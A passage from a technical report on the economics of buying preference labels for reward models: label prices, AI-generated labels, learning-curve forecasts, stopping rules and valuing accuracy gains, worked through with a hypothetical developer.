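2. Train on these 32,000 labels and measure the error on the usual random test set. In the invented example, 32,000 random labels gave an error of 31.4% and all 64,000 gave 30.4%. A result near 31.4% means that selection didn't help. A result near 30.4% means that the 16,000 selected labels were worth about as much as all 48,000. Distinguishing the two takes about 7,800 test comparisons and several training runs.
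3. If the rule looks promising, buy two batches of 4,000 labels on the current policy's responses to the same prompts, one with random pairs and one with selected pairs. Pick the selected pairs with a reward model trained on 4,000 of the older labels.
4. Record how long each judgment takes, and have a second labeler judge some pairs from both batches. Selected pairs may be slower to judge and produce more disagreement.
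5. Add each batch to the same 4,000 older labels and train again. If a selected label is worth three random ones, the errors should be about 32.6% and 34.1%, a gap that roughly 3,500 test comparisons can detect. If the developer added the batches to all 64,000 labels instead, the gap would be less than 0.2 points.
6. Train a policy on each of the two combined sets, and check general benchmarks as well as win rates.

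The first trial cannot test new responses, and the live trial starts from far fewer labels than the developer has, so a selection rule that does better in both may not have the same advantage at 64,000 labels. It is safer to use the rule for part of the next delivery and choose the rest at random. The random labels extend the original learning curve and supply new test comparisons. If the selected labels keep doing better, the developer can increase their share.

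## What labels cost and what else the money could buy

The hypothetical developer expects another 64,000 randomly chosen labels to make the reward model about 0.8 points more accurate. Whether to buy them depends on their price and on what else the money could buy. The developer could instead pay people to write example answers, have an AI system do the labeling, or train a larger reward model.

### From hourly pay to the price of a label

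Labeling companies rarely publish a price per label, but they advertise hourly pay widely. A developer can turn pay into a price with this formula:

cost per pair = (hourly pay × raters per pair) / (judgments per hour × share accepted × (1 − vendor's share))

The share accepted is the fraction of judgments that pass quality checks. The vendor's share is the part of the developer's payment that the labeling company keeps.

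Many of the public pay figures come from Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article in the Swedish business publication Dagens PS, cites Mercor's summary of data from job sites, in which pay for training AI models averages $31 an hour and simple tasks pay $12–25. Mercor's own average is $111, and it advertises $110–250 for doctors and $60–150 for lawyers. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* describes similar offers, with maximum pay ranging from $45 for a video editor to $250 for a dermatologist.

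Some offers are much higher. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) mentions experts who earn hundreds of dollars an hour, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report of $400 for civil rights attorneys. The same report gives $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and at most $120 for software engineers, so $400 is a poor guide to typical expert pay. Advertised rates can also mislead at the low end, since Dagens PS cites data labelers who report earning as little as €3 an hour.

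Reported figures for Mercor allow a rough estimate of the vendor's share. Dagens PS reports that Mercor's gross revenue passed an annual rate of $2 billion in June, and The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that the company pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Mercor keeps about 27% of its revenue if it pays that much every day of the year, and nearly half if it does so only on working days. The examples below use 25%, which may be too low.

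### A generalist and a doctor

The table shows the cost of a label from a generalist earning roughly average pay and of one from a doctor paid in the middle of Mercor's range. Only the pay comes from published figures.

| | Generalist | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $30 | $180 |
| Judgments per hour (assumed) | 20 | 4 |
| Share accepted (assumed) | 80% | 90% |
| Vendor's share (assumed) | 25% | 25% |
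| **Cost per label** | **$2.50** | **$67** |
| Raters per pair (assumed) | 1 | 2 |
| **Cost per pair** | **$2.50** | **$133** |

Labeling speed is the most uncertain assumption. A generalist's labels cost $0.83 each if a judgment takes one minute and $8.33 if it takes ten. A developer can time a few dozen judgments on real prompts before asking for a quote.

Older estimates are lower. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites $0.67 per comparison from Google Cloud's labeling service. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses $1.30, derived from a 2022 project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000. The $1.30 covers only labelers' pay, and this report's comparable estimate is about $1.90. The difference between the two is well within the uncertainty about how fast labelers work.

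At $2.50 each, the developer's next 64,000 labels would cost $160,000. That comes to $200,000 per point of reward-model accuracy, or between about $114,000 and $400,000 over the forecast's range. The previous 32,000 labels raised accuracy by one point and would have cost $80,000 at the same price.

The doctor's label costs 27 times as much as the generalist's. By the earlier formula for labels of different quality, even an error-free label from the doctor is worth that price only if generalists are right less than about 60% of the time. In the invented example, two labelers agree on 74% of pairs, so each would side with the majority about 85% of the time. An error-free label would then be worth only about two of theirs. But the formula assumes that errors are random, and on medical questions generalists may consistently prefer confident but dangerous answers.

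Much of the expert pay in these advertisements is for work other than comparing responses. Mercor's experts write medical cases, legal questions and math problems that are hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answer. Mercor's chief executive says demand is three to four times what the company can supply. He has an interest in saying so, but a developer placing a large order for expert labels should still allow for delays or higher prices.

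Retraining a small reward model adds little to the total cost. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, updating only a small share of the weights, on a graphics processor that rents for about $1.75 an hour. That comes to about $0.0002 per example. (The paper gives $0.00001, apparently an arithmetic slip.) Testing with people costs far more. The 7,800 comparisons needed to detect a one-point gain in accuracy would cost $19,500. Confirming that the new policy beats the old one 50.6% of the time would take about 50,000 judgments, or $125,000, almost as much as the batch itself.

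### Example answers or comparisons

A demonstration is an example answer that the policy learns to imitate during instruction tuning. It usually takes longer to produce than a comparison. Raghavendra and colleagues tested how to divide a budget between demonstrations and comparisons, with more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs on four tasks: summarization, helpfulness, following precise instructions and grade-school math.

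The experiments started from untuned language models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples. At each budget, demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the examples, and preference pairs made up the rest. The model learned from the demonstrations first and then from the pairs, mostly through DPO.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, policies generally did better when a larger share went to preference pairs. On summarization, helpfulness and math, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations matched 20,000 examples with 75% demonstrations, so a poor mix could require four times as many examples for the same result.

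Leaving out demonstrations worked poorly, especially in math. The untuned model often answered with a bare number, while the training data used numbered steps. DPO penalizes large departures from the starting policy, which probably made the new format hard to learn. The team read 50 responses from a policy trained only on 10,000 preference pairs and found that it attempted some steps but had not learned the exact format. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations largely fixed this and improved results on math and similar benchmarks by 15–20%. Weakening the penalty helped only slightly.

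In these results, a demonstration is assumed to cost the same as a comparison. Raghavendra and colleagues then varied the price of a demonstration from ten times that of a comparison to one fifth of it, using the math and instruction-following results for Llama 3.1 8B. Demonstrations were the better purchase only with small budgets or when they cost much less than comparisons. At most price ratios, buying some demonstrations first and then spending more on comparisons worked best.

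The paper puts the price ratio of human demonstrations to comparisons between 2:1 and 1:1. Its sources give prices of $0.50–1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison, which is a ratio between 1.5:1 and 0.75:1. The ratio is probably higher for long answers. If the generalist in the table needs 15 minutes to write one, a demonstration costs $12.50, five times as much as a comparison. At those prices, the 5,000-example mix would cost $25,000, and the 20,000-example mix that it matched would cost $200,000.

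These results have several limits. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the team tested only offline methods, which train on a fixed set of pairs. GPT-4o judged two of the tasks and generated the math data. Even the best mix improved math only modestly over demonstrations alone. The team also studied how to divide a budget when starting from nothing, whereas the hypothetical developer already has 64,000 comparisons, more than three times the largest budget tested.

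The results still suggest which data to buy for a new kind of request. If the policy can't yet produce an acceptable answer, people can only compare bad ones, so a few hundred demonstrations are likely to help more. Once the policy sometimes produces good answers, comparisons are usually the better purchase.

*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) treats a similar problem mathematically, dividing a budget between correct labels and comparisons of AI-generated labels. Its method learns the best split as data comes in. The guarantees cover the accuracy of statistical estimates, not the quality of a policy trained on the data.

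### AI-generated data at equal cost

Early comparisons of human and AI feedback, such as Google's 2023 RLAIF experiments, used equal numbers of examples from each source. Banerjee and colleagues point out that this ignores the price difference, so they compared the two at equal cost. By their accounting, a human example cost $1.30, while a synthetic one cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summarization.

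For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts and two responses to each, and a 32-billion-parameter model judged the responses. The team trained three models with 7–8 billion parameters, first to imitate the preferred responses and then with DPO on the pairs. They tested each data source at budgets of $100 to $1,000, and human data also at $13,000. An AI judge compared the trained models' responses with reference answers.

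At every budget where the team tested both, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. Most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars, after which results leveled off or declined. Human data needed much more money:

- On helpfulness, $13,000 of human data from HelpSteer3, a successor to the HelpSteer2 dataset, beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models.
- On summarization, human data never caught up. Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% with synthetic data.
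- Small amounts of human data made Qwen2.5 7B worse at summarization. Its win rate fell from 41% to 20% with 230 examples and took about 6,000 examples to recover.

The comparison is between whole datasets, so it does not isolate the value of human judgment. For helpfulness, $1,000 buys 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones. The policy imitates the preferred responses before it learns from any preference pairs, so much of the synthetic data's advantage could come from having more responses to imitate. Results also varied widely among the human sources. On helpfulness, models trained on Reddit votes ended up below their untrained starting points in all three cases, while HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed explicit guidelines, kept improving results.

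An AI judge could also favor models trained on AI preferences. To check for this, two of the researchers judged 50 comparisons per task themselves. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with one researcher 72% of the time and with the other 76%, while the researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summarization, the judge agreed with each researcher more often than the researchers agreed with each other. With only 50 comparisons per task, however, each of these figures is uncertain by more than ten percentage points.

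The case for buying synthetic data first is strong for a developer starting from scratch. It is weaker for one who already has 64,000 human labels, because the cheap early gains may already be gone and the synthetic data stopped helping at well below $1,000 of spending. The study also found a simple warning sign of overtraining, the share of responses that stop before finishing their last sentence. As spending on synthetic helpfulness data rose to $1,000, that share rose from 5.5% to 17.5% for Olmo 3 7B, and the model's win rate fell from 88% to 79%.

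### Errors that do not average out

Whether cheap AI labels can replace human ones depends on the kind of mistakes the AI judge makes. As with hurried labelers, only random errors average out over many labels. A consistent preference for polished but wrong answers would therefore leave a higher error, measured against human judgments, no matter how many AI labels were added.

Repeating the judgment doesn't solve this. Banerjee and colleagues had their AI judge vote 32 times on each pair, in random order, and used the majority. On helpfulness, 92% of votes matched the majority on average, so most of the judge's opinions were stable whether or not people shared them. Judging accounted for almost all of the cost. With one vote per pair, an example would have cost about $0.0005 instead of $0.01 and, by the formula for noisy labels, carried roughly 70% as much information about the judge's preferences.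 If the judge's main errors are stable, the extra votes are a poor use of money.

The rate of agreement with people gives a first estimate of an AI label's worth. If the AI judge agrees with a human labeler on a share *A* of pairs, and two human labelers agree on a share *H*, an AI label is worth about

((2A − 1) / (2H − 1))²

human labels, assuming random errors and equally contentious pairs. In the invented example, *H* is 74%. If *A* is 70%, an AI label is worth about 0.7 human labels and costs a small fraction as much.

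*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives some reason to doubt that assumption. In its agreement analysis, AI annotation alone scored 75% on objective pairs and 63% on subjective ones, while human annotation alone scored 81% and 76%. If the errors were random, an AI label would have been worth about two thirds of a human label on objective pairs and a quarter on subjective ones. But filtering a batch with AI judges alone improved the reward model by only 0.1 points, while human filtering of the same batch improved it by 2.3. Errors shared across the AI judges would explain such a large gap, though chance could account for some of it because the test covered only one round of curation.

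Human labels contributed most when people and AI judges worked together. The full procedure reached 93% agreement on objective pairs and 84% on subjective ones, better than either alone. Each round had three steps:

1. Test the current reward model on human-verified pairs to find its mistakes.
2. Look for unverified pairs that resemble them. A pair the reward model gets wrong brings in eight similar ones, while a pair it gets right with 90% confidence brings in one.
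3. Have several AI models label the new pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in their instructions as examples.

Adding those examples improved the reward model by 0.9 points over AI annotation without them. People therefore influenced many pairs that they never judged.

Mixing human and synthetic data was less successful. Banerjee and colleagues spent between 95% and 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. At their prices, spending even 1% on synthetic data buys about 1.3 synthetic examples per human one for helpfulness and 0.7 for summarization. No mixture had a higher average win rate than the better source alone, and some did worse than either source alone. Together, the two studies suggest using human labels to find and correct the AI judge's mistakes rather than pooling the datasets.

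The "human" labels in *Skywork-Reward-V2* also came from people who could consult search engines and AI assistants, so they cost more than quick judgments and are not purely human. Its AI judges are no longer current, and the paper says it could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models at scale. Better judges may make fewer errors, but a developer can test for shared ones directly:

1. Have the AI judge label the held-out comparisons, and measure its agreement with the human labels.
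2. Repeat with a majority of many votes, and then with a judge from another model family. If agreement with people barely rises, the remaining errors are probably shared.
3. Relabel 32,000 of the training pairs with the AI judge, add them to the other 32,000 human labels and retrain. In the invented example, an error near 30.4% means the AI labels are about as useful as human ones. An error near 31.4% means they add nothing, and a higher one means they do harm.

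These checks should cover safety and each important kind of request separately, because an AI judge can agree with people on average and still miss one kind of failure almost every time.

### A larger reward model or written criteria

Training a larger reward model on the existing labels is worth trying before buying more. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, doubling the reward model's size brought a larger gain than doubling the labels. At Raghavendra and colleagues' computing price, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 64,000 labels costs about $11, and training one twice as large would cost about $22. Sixteen repeated runs of the larger model and ten more for tuning would cost less than $600 in total. Updating all the weights costs more, and a larger reward model also makes scoring more expensive throughout policy training.

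Written grading criteria are more expensive. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature, follows a writer whom Mercor hired after an advertisement offering $45 an hour or more. She and several hundred others wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made those answers ideal. Each task took several hours. If a task takes three hours at $45 an hour and the vendor again keeps 25% of the price, it costs $180, or as much as 72 generalist comparisons.

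An AI judge can apply a prompt's criteria to every response the policy writes, while a comparison covers only two. Criteria make most sense for work that generalists can't judge and programs can't check, such as a financial analysis. To see whether they help, the developer can have the AI judge label the same test comparisons with and without them, then check which labels match people's more often.

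### The cost of the same gain

Each cost in this table is for a gain of 0.8 points in accuracy on the hypothetical developer's held-out human comparisons. The costs exclude testing.

| Route | Purchase | Cost | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random generalist labels | 64,000 at $2.50 | $160,000 | The learning-curve forecast holds |
| Selected generalist labels | 21,000 at $2.50 | $53,000 | Each is worth three random labels |
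| Expert labels | 31,000 at $67 | $2 million | Experts make no errors |
| AI labels, random errors | 92,000 at $0.01 | $900 | Each is worth 0.7 human labels |
| AI labels, shared errors | Any number | May be unreachable | The judge's errors raise the floor |
| Larger reward model | Twice the parameters, 26 training runs | Under $600 | Older gains from size still apply |

The ranking of the routes is more reliable than the amounts. The estimate for AI labels depends most on its condition, since the same purchase could bring the full gain or none. The estimate for expert labels applies to ordinary prompts, and expert labels would do much better on a medical test set where generalists often guess.

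Demonstrations and written criteria don't fit in the table because neither directly trains the reward model to predict human choices. To compare them with labels, the developer has to train policies and measure their quality. By the earlier forecast, $160,000 of random labels would give a policy that beats the current one about 50.6% of the time. Demonstrations would be the better purchase if they achieved the same win rate for less money.

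For the two cheapest routes, the $19,500 test set would cost far more than the training. The developer can use the same test set for every route, so it makes sense to try a larger reward model and AI labels before signing a contract for human labels. If either brings a clear gain, the developer should measure the learning curve again, because the next 64,000 human labels may then add less than 0.8 points.

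## Deciding whether to buy

A developer should buy *m* more labels if

V × E[gain] > c × m + F

V is the value of one point of reward-model accuracy, and E[gain] is the gain in points, averaged over the forecasts the developer considers possible. From here on, c is the price of a label rather than the floor of a learning curve. F is the fixed cost of retraining the reward model, rerunning the policy optimization and testing the result.

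### How many labels to hold

If the error follows a power law, with or without a floor, the next label lowers it by about abn^(−(1+b)) points. The label is worth buying as long as V times that amount exceeds its price. Setting the two equal gives the stopping size:

Vabn^(−(1+b)) = c

n* = (Vab / c)^(1/(1+b))

On a logarithmic curve the next label lowers the error by a/n points, so n* = Va/c.

The stopping size, n*, includes the labels already held. It doesn't depend on F, because F is the same for a batch of any size. A developer therefore needs n* to choose the batch size and the full rule to decide whether to buy a batch at all. The floor isn't in the formula for n* either, but it affects the fitted values of a and b.

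Suppose the developer values a point of accuracy at $200,000, gets a quote of $2 a label (a little below the earlier estimate of $2.50) and expects to spend $50,000 on the run and its evaluation. Going from 64,000 to 128,000 labels then costs $178,000.

| Fitted curve | Stopping size n* | Gain from doubling | Worth of the gain | Profit after $178,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | 111,000 | 0.82 points | $163,000 | −$15,000 |
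| Power law without a floor | 173,000 | 1.24 points | $249,000 | $71,000 |
| Logarithmic | 200,500 | 1.39 points | $278,000 | $100,000 |

For the first curve, Vab/c is 200,000 × 120.3 × 0.3 / 2, or about 3.6 million, and raising that to the power 1/1.3 gives 111,000. The developer holds 64,000 labels, so reaching the formula's optimum would take 47,000 more. Buying them would earn $38,000 before subtracting F but lose $12,000 after. If the curve with a floor is right, no batch of any size is worth its cost.

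At $5 a label, the first curve's stopping size falls to about 55,000, fewer than the developer already holds, so buying another label would lose money even if retraining and testing were free. The other two curves still give stopping sizes of 73,000 and 80,000, but buying enough labels to reach either size would earn less than $10,000 before subtracting F.

At $0.70 a label, doubling would pay under all three curves. *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 for each pair its annotators judged. But some of the paper's authors did part of that work unpaid, and the team of fewer than 20 people produced only 2,000 to 3,000 judgments a week. At that pace, 64,000 labels would take five to seven months, and the policy might have changed considerably by then.

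The rule treats F as fixed, although a developer can also spend more on computing to get more out of existing labels. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a method for splitting a budget between acquiring data and training on it. There is little to split in this example, because training a small reward model once costs about as much as a handful of labels.

### Weighing the three curves

If the three curves are equally likely, doubling earns an average of $52,000, so the developer should buy. But equal odds are hard to defend, because the curve with a floor predicted the results at the held-out sizes much better than the other two did.

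*Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling* (Dimitrakakis and Savu-Krohn, 2007) describes a method that gives each of several possible curve shapes a starting probability. After each measurement of the error, the method multiplies each curve's probability by how likely the measurement would be if that curve were correct, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The paper uses three shapes, in which the distance to the final error shrinks exponentially with the number of labels, in proportion to its inverse, or in proportion to its inverse square root.

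Applying this to the developer's five averages, with their half-point intervals, changes the probabilities from one third each to 77% for the power law with a floor, 16% for the power law without one and 7% for the logarithmic curve. The 77% is too high because the first curve has three adjustable constants and the others have two. A standard correction for the extra constant gives 55%, 31% and 14%.

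| Odds (floor, no floor, logarithmic) | Expected profit from buying | Worth of knowing the true curve |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | $52,000 | $5,000 |
| 55%, 31%, 14% | $28,000 | $8,000 |
| 77%, 16%, 7% | $7,000 | $11,000 |
| 90%, 7%, 3% | −$5,000 | $8,000 |

Buying remains the better choice until the developer is about 85% sure of the curve with a floor.

The table still makes the decision look clearer than it is, because it treats each fitted curve as exact. The purchase breaks even at a gain of 0.89 points, close to the middle of the forecast range of 0.4 to 1.4. A developer who plans on a gain of 0.8 points would expect to lose $18,000. Labeler disagreement is also evidence against the two steeper curves, but the lowest floor it allows still permits a gain of about 1.1 points, which would earn $42,000.

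Developers who don't want to assign probabilities to the curves can compare the largest regret from each choice, where regret is the shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. Over the forecast range, the largest regret is $98,000 for buying and $102,000 for declining, so the two choices are nearly tied by this method.

The case for buying is therefore slight, which is one more reason to try the larger reward model first.

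### What better information is worth

The expected value of information is how much a developer's expected profit would rise if they could learn something before deciding. It is zero if nothing they could learn would change their decision.

If the three curves are equally likely, the developer would buy the batch without knowing which one is true. Learning the true curve would help only if it was the one with a floor, because the developer would then save $15,000 by not buying. That has a one in three chance, so the information is worth about $5,000. With other odds, it is worth at most about $12,500. Treating the gain as normally distributed, with a mean of 0.8 points and a standard deviation of 0.25, gives a similar value of $12,000. At $5 a label, the information is worth nothing, because doubling loses money under every curve.

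By these figures, learning which curve is right is worth at most $12,500, which limits what the developer should spend on research before deciding. A small test batch can't separate the curves, which predict gains of 0.15, 0.22 and 0.24 points from 8,000 more labels. Telling the lowest from the highest would take about 1.1 million test comparisons if the old and new reward models differ in correctness on 10% of them. The two models would share most of their training data, so they might differ on only 2%, but the test would still need more than 200,000 comparisons, which would cost over $400,000 at $2 each. Even after the full doubling, telling the two power laws apart would take about 43,000 comparisons if the models differ on 10%.

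*SLDBench v2* (2026) found a related problem in tests where AI agents buy experimental results and look for the formula behind them. When the formula was fixed in advance, cheap results added little. The results that best identified it came from widely different scales and cost the most. With budgets of up to 5% of the full price, buying results at random or across the price range beat buying the cheapest first on 63–77% of tasks.

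Small training sets are an exception to that pattern for a developer who already holds the labels. With 1,000 labels, the three fitted curves predict errors of 41.1%, 38.9% and 38.5%. If results are averaged over enough training runs, a few thousand test comparisons could distinguish the first curve from the other two. A result from so few labels would only be suggestive, but the experiment would be much cheaper than a test batch.

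A test batch can also show how long the new prompts take to judge, how often labelers agree and how many judgments fail the vendor's checks. Any of these could change the price or the forecast enough to reverse a close decision.

*When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) proves that, in its model of follow-up data collection, the rule with the smallest worst-case regret always collects a free follow-up observation, then acts on the average of that observation and the original one. A developer should likewise use any test labels and past learning curves already available before paying for new labels.

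### Buying in batches

A developer can also buy some of the labels first and then decide whether to buy more. Dimitrakakis and Savu-Krohn give a general rule for when to stop. At each point, the developer compares the expected cost of stopping now with the expected cost of buying *k* more labels and then deciding, and stops only if no value of *k* does better. Money already spent does not enter the comparison, so a team that keeps collecting labels because it has already spent a lot on the contract is making a mistake, unless canceling would cost as much as continuing.

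Their practical method looks only one or two labels ahead to keep the calculation manageable. (The stopping test in the printed algorithm appears to be reversed.) Looking one label ahead fails when each round has a fixed cost, because no single label can repay $50,000. The developer has to consider whole batches.

Mohr and van Rijn point out a related gap in an earlier method, in which the buyer stops the first time measured utility falls. The method includes no fixed cost per batch, so nothing would discourage the buyer from ordering one label at a time. The buyer would also stop too early if noise made one measurement look worse than the last.

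In the invented example, splitting the purchase into two batches of 32,000 and paying F each time gives these results:

| Fitted curve | Profit from the first batch | Profit from the second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | −$14,000 | −$50,000 |
| Power law without a floor | $33,000 | −$12,000 |
| Logarithmic | $49,000 | $1,000 |

The total is $50,000 lower than for a single purchase under every curve, and that difference is far more than any information from the first batch could be worth. The second batch barely breaks even under the most optimistic curve.

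A better arrangement is to split the delivery and postpone most of the expense. After the first 32,000 labels, the developer retrains only the reward model, tests it on the comparisons it already has, and checks how often the new labelers agree. It runs the policy training and human evaluation only after all the labels arrive. The contract should let the developer cancel the second half if quality is poor.

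This can catch a vendor whose labelers misunderstood the instructions, though it won't show which curve is right. It also lets the developer do an on-policy refresh before the second half, if they can afford one.

### Putting a value on a point

The result depends heavily on V, the hardest of the three amounts to estimate. Mohr and van Rijn say the main difficulty in using utility curves is finding a common scale for costs and performance.

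Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues (2021), in *Hitting the Target*, suggest a scale based on mistakes. They add the cost of the labels to the cost of every error the model will make over its lifetime:

total cost = error rate × predictions × cost per error + labels × price per label

One point of accuracy is then worth the number of predictions times the cost per error, divided by 100.

In one example, a model reads 336,000 mammograms over a year. A missed cancer costs $21,484 more to treat because it is found at a later stage, while a false alarm costs nothing because a radiologist corrects it. The two errors are equally common, so the average error costs $10,742, and one percentage point of accuracy is worth about $36 million. A radiologist's label costs $13.60, so a one-point gain would pay for more than 2.6 million labels.

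In the other example, an advertiser uses a model to make 2,000 predictions about who will buy a product, and each error costs $20. A point of accuracy is therefore worth $400, which buys only 400 labels at $1 each. The team compared 13 published rules for deciding when to stop labeling and found that the best choice depended on these costs. Rules that stopped late did best for the mammograms, while rules that stopped as soon as accuracy leveled off did best for the advertiser. The team tested small classifiers that choose their own training examples, so the rankings may not apply to reward models, but the method for calculating V does.

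The mammogram figure counts only treatment costs and leaves out the harm to the patient. A developer who uses this formula should check which consequences it gives no monetary value.

The formula also needs an extra step for preference labels, because a reward model's mistakes don't reach customers directly. At $200,000 a point, a gain of 0.8 points is worth $160,000. By the earlier forecast, the resulting policy would beat the current one about 50.6% of the time and lose 49.4%, a net improvement on 1.2% of responses. If the product serves 100 million responses before another model replaces it, that is a net 1.2 million better responses. By setting V at $200,000, the developer is therefore valuing each better response at about 13 cents. That may be too much for a free chatbot and far too little for a service that drafts contracts.

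Working backward like this makes V easier to challenge. If people in the company think a better response is worth 5 cents, V falls to about $75,000, and doubling loses money under all three curves. V should be higher if the labels will also help train the next model, though their value will shrink as that model's responses become less like the labeled ones.

### When the goal is a required score

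Sometimes a developer needs to reach a particular score, and improvements short of it are worth little. For a coding model, *SERA* (2026) plots benchmark score against total dollars spent on generating data and training, fits a power law with a ceiling, and solves it for the cost of matching a rival system. The fitted ceiling is about 70%, but *SERA* warns that this estimate lies well beyond its data.

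*Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) accounts for the risk of missing a target score, which a single estimate of the required spending leaves out. The developer in its model has a target score, a price per example, a limited number of rounds in which to buy data, and a penalty for missing the target after the last round. In the paper's opening example, a startup has five years to build an object detector for self-driving cars. Images cost about $1 each, and the startup loses $1 million in expected profit if the detector falls short.

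Their method has three steps:

1. Train on growing subsets of the data already held, resample the results and fit a learning curve to each resample.
2. Work out from each curve how much data the target needs, which gives a range of possible requirements with a probability for each.
3. Choose the purchases for all remaining rounds that minimize the expected cost of the data plus the expected penalty. After each round, measure the score and repeat.

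If only one round remains and buying is worthwhile, a developer who accepts a 10% risk of missing the target should buy enough data to reach it in 90% of the possible cases. A higher penalty for missing the target justifies accepting less risk and buying more data.

Mahmood and colleagues simulated purchases for six image datasets, with one, three or five rounds. They compared their method with buying the amount that a single fitted power law predicted, the approach that underestimated requirements in the earlier image study. The table shows how often each method missed the target.

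| Dataset | Rounds | Single power law | Mahmood and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 99% | 37% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 56% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 86% | 29% |
| Road mapping | 1 | 95% | 52% |
| Road mapping | 5 | 62% | 0% |

The new method missed the target less than 10% of the time in 11 of the 18 combinations of dataset and number of rounds. (The paper's text gives 12, but its table supports 11.) The single power law missed more than 30% of the time in 15. The improvement required extra data. Among runs that reached the target, the new method spent at most 50% more than the minimum in 12 combinations, but about three times the minimum in the worst.

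The penalty in these simulations was at least a million times the price of an example, which strongly favors buying too much over too little. The targets were also all reachable, because the team chose them from scores that the full datasets had achieved. A developer buying preference labels can't be sure that their target is reachable.

For example, the hypothetical developer might need an error of 29%, which takes 112,000, 124,000 or 221,000 labels in total, depending on which curve is right. If the three curves are equally likely, stopping at 124,000 labels leaves a one-in-three chance of missing the target. Buying enough to reach 221,000 costs another $194,000, which is worthwhile only if missing the target would cost more than about $580,000. But the measurements are also consistent with an error floor as high as 29.5%, in which case no number of labels would reach the target.

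### Required failure rates in safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If it requires that fewer than one response in 10,000 cause serious harm, the developer cannot calculate the value of more labels by multiplying V by a gain, because a policy that fails once in 5,000 responses does not meet the requirement, however much better it is than the previous one.

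The developer then looks for the cheapest combination of measures that meets the requirement. The framework of Mahmood and colleagues still helps with budgeting if the penalty represents the cost of not releasing the product. If it represented the cost of the harm, the lowest-cost option could be to accept the penalty and release an unsafe model.

Preference labels alone may be a very expensive way to reach a low failure rate. If the failure rate falls as a power law in the number of labels, with an exponent of 0.3 and no floor, cutting it tenfold takes about 2,150 times as many labels (10^(1/0.3)), compared with ten times as many if the exponent is 1. A developer should measure the exponent on the safety domain itself, and compare buying more labels with other safeguards, such as a filter that checks responses before users see them.

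Verifying that the policy meets the requirement also costs money. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 sampled responses with no failures. At $2 per judgment, that costs $60,000, more than F in the running example. With one failure among the 30,000, the developer could show only that failures are rarer than about one in 6,300. Retesting new versions until one happens to pass would weaken the evidence, so the developer should fix the number of attempts in advance or require a larger sample for each new attempt.

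### The record to keep

A developer who writes down each forecast before buying can learn how far to trust the next one. The entry for the running example might look like this:

| Item | Entry before the purchase |
|---|---|
| Purchase | 64,000 random labels at $2, same instructions and prompt mix |
| Forecast | 0.8 points of accuracy, with a range of 0.4 to 1.4 |
| Curve odds | 55% power law with a floor, 31% without, 14% logarithmic |
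| Values | V = $200,000, F = $50,000 |
| Test | The same 7,800 comparisons as before, plus separate safety sets |
| Reasons to cancel | Labeler agreement well below 74%, or a safety decline beyond the agreed limit |
| Stopping rule | No more random labels after this batch unless the price, V or the curve changes |

Under all three curves, buying should stop after this batch. Another doubling would cost $306,000 and have to add 1.53 points to be worth buying, but even the logarithmic curve predicts only 1.39. Smaller batches wouldn't repay F under any of the curves either.

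Once the results arrive, the developer records the measured gain, its uncertainty, the actual costs and the change in the policy. A decision not to buy is also worth recording, because later evidence may show that it was a mistake.

One result says little about a forecast this small. With 7,800 test comparisons, the measured gain has an uncertainty of about 0.7 points either way. Combined with the uncertainty in the forecast, that makes any result from about −0.1 to 1.7 points unsurprising, even before counting variation between training runs. More reliable signs of a bad forecast are:

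- The results of several purchases all fall on the same side of their forecasts. Four in a row would happen by chance about one time in eight, and six in a row about one time in 32.
- The fitted floor or the best-predicting formula changes substantially when the new point joins the curve.
- The new labels have a different agreement rate, or a reward model trained only on them does much better or worse than one trained on the same number of old labels.
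- The reward model improves as expected and the policy doesn't, which points to a problem with the conversion between them.
- One domain accounts for most of the gain, so the average curve no longer describes the others.

Mohr and van Rijn know of no method that explicitly estimates how uncertain it is that the chosen family of formulas is right. As a practical substitute, a developer can use its record of past forecast errors. If previous gains averaged 70% of their forecasts, the developer could reduce the next forecast from 0.8 to about 0.56 points, at which the purchase would lose around $66,000.
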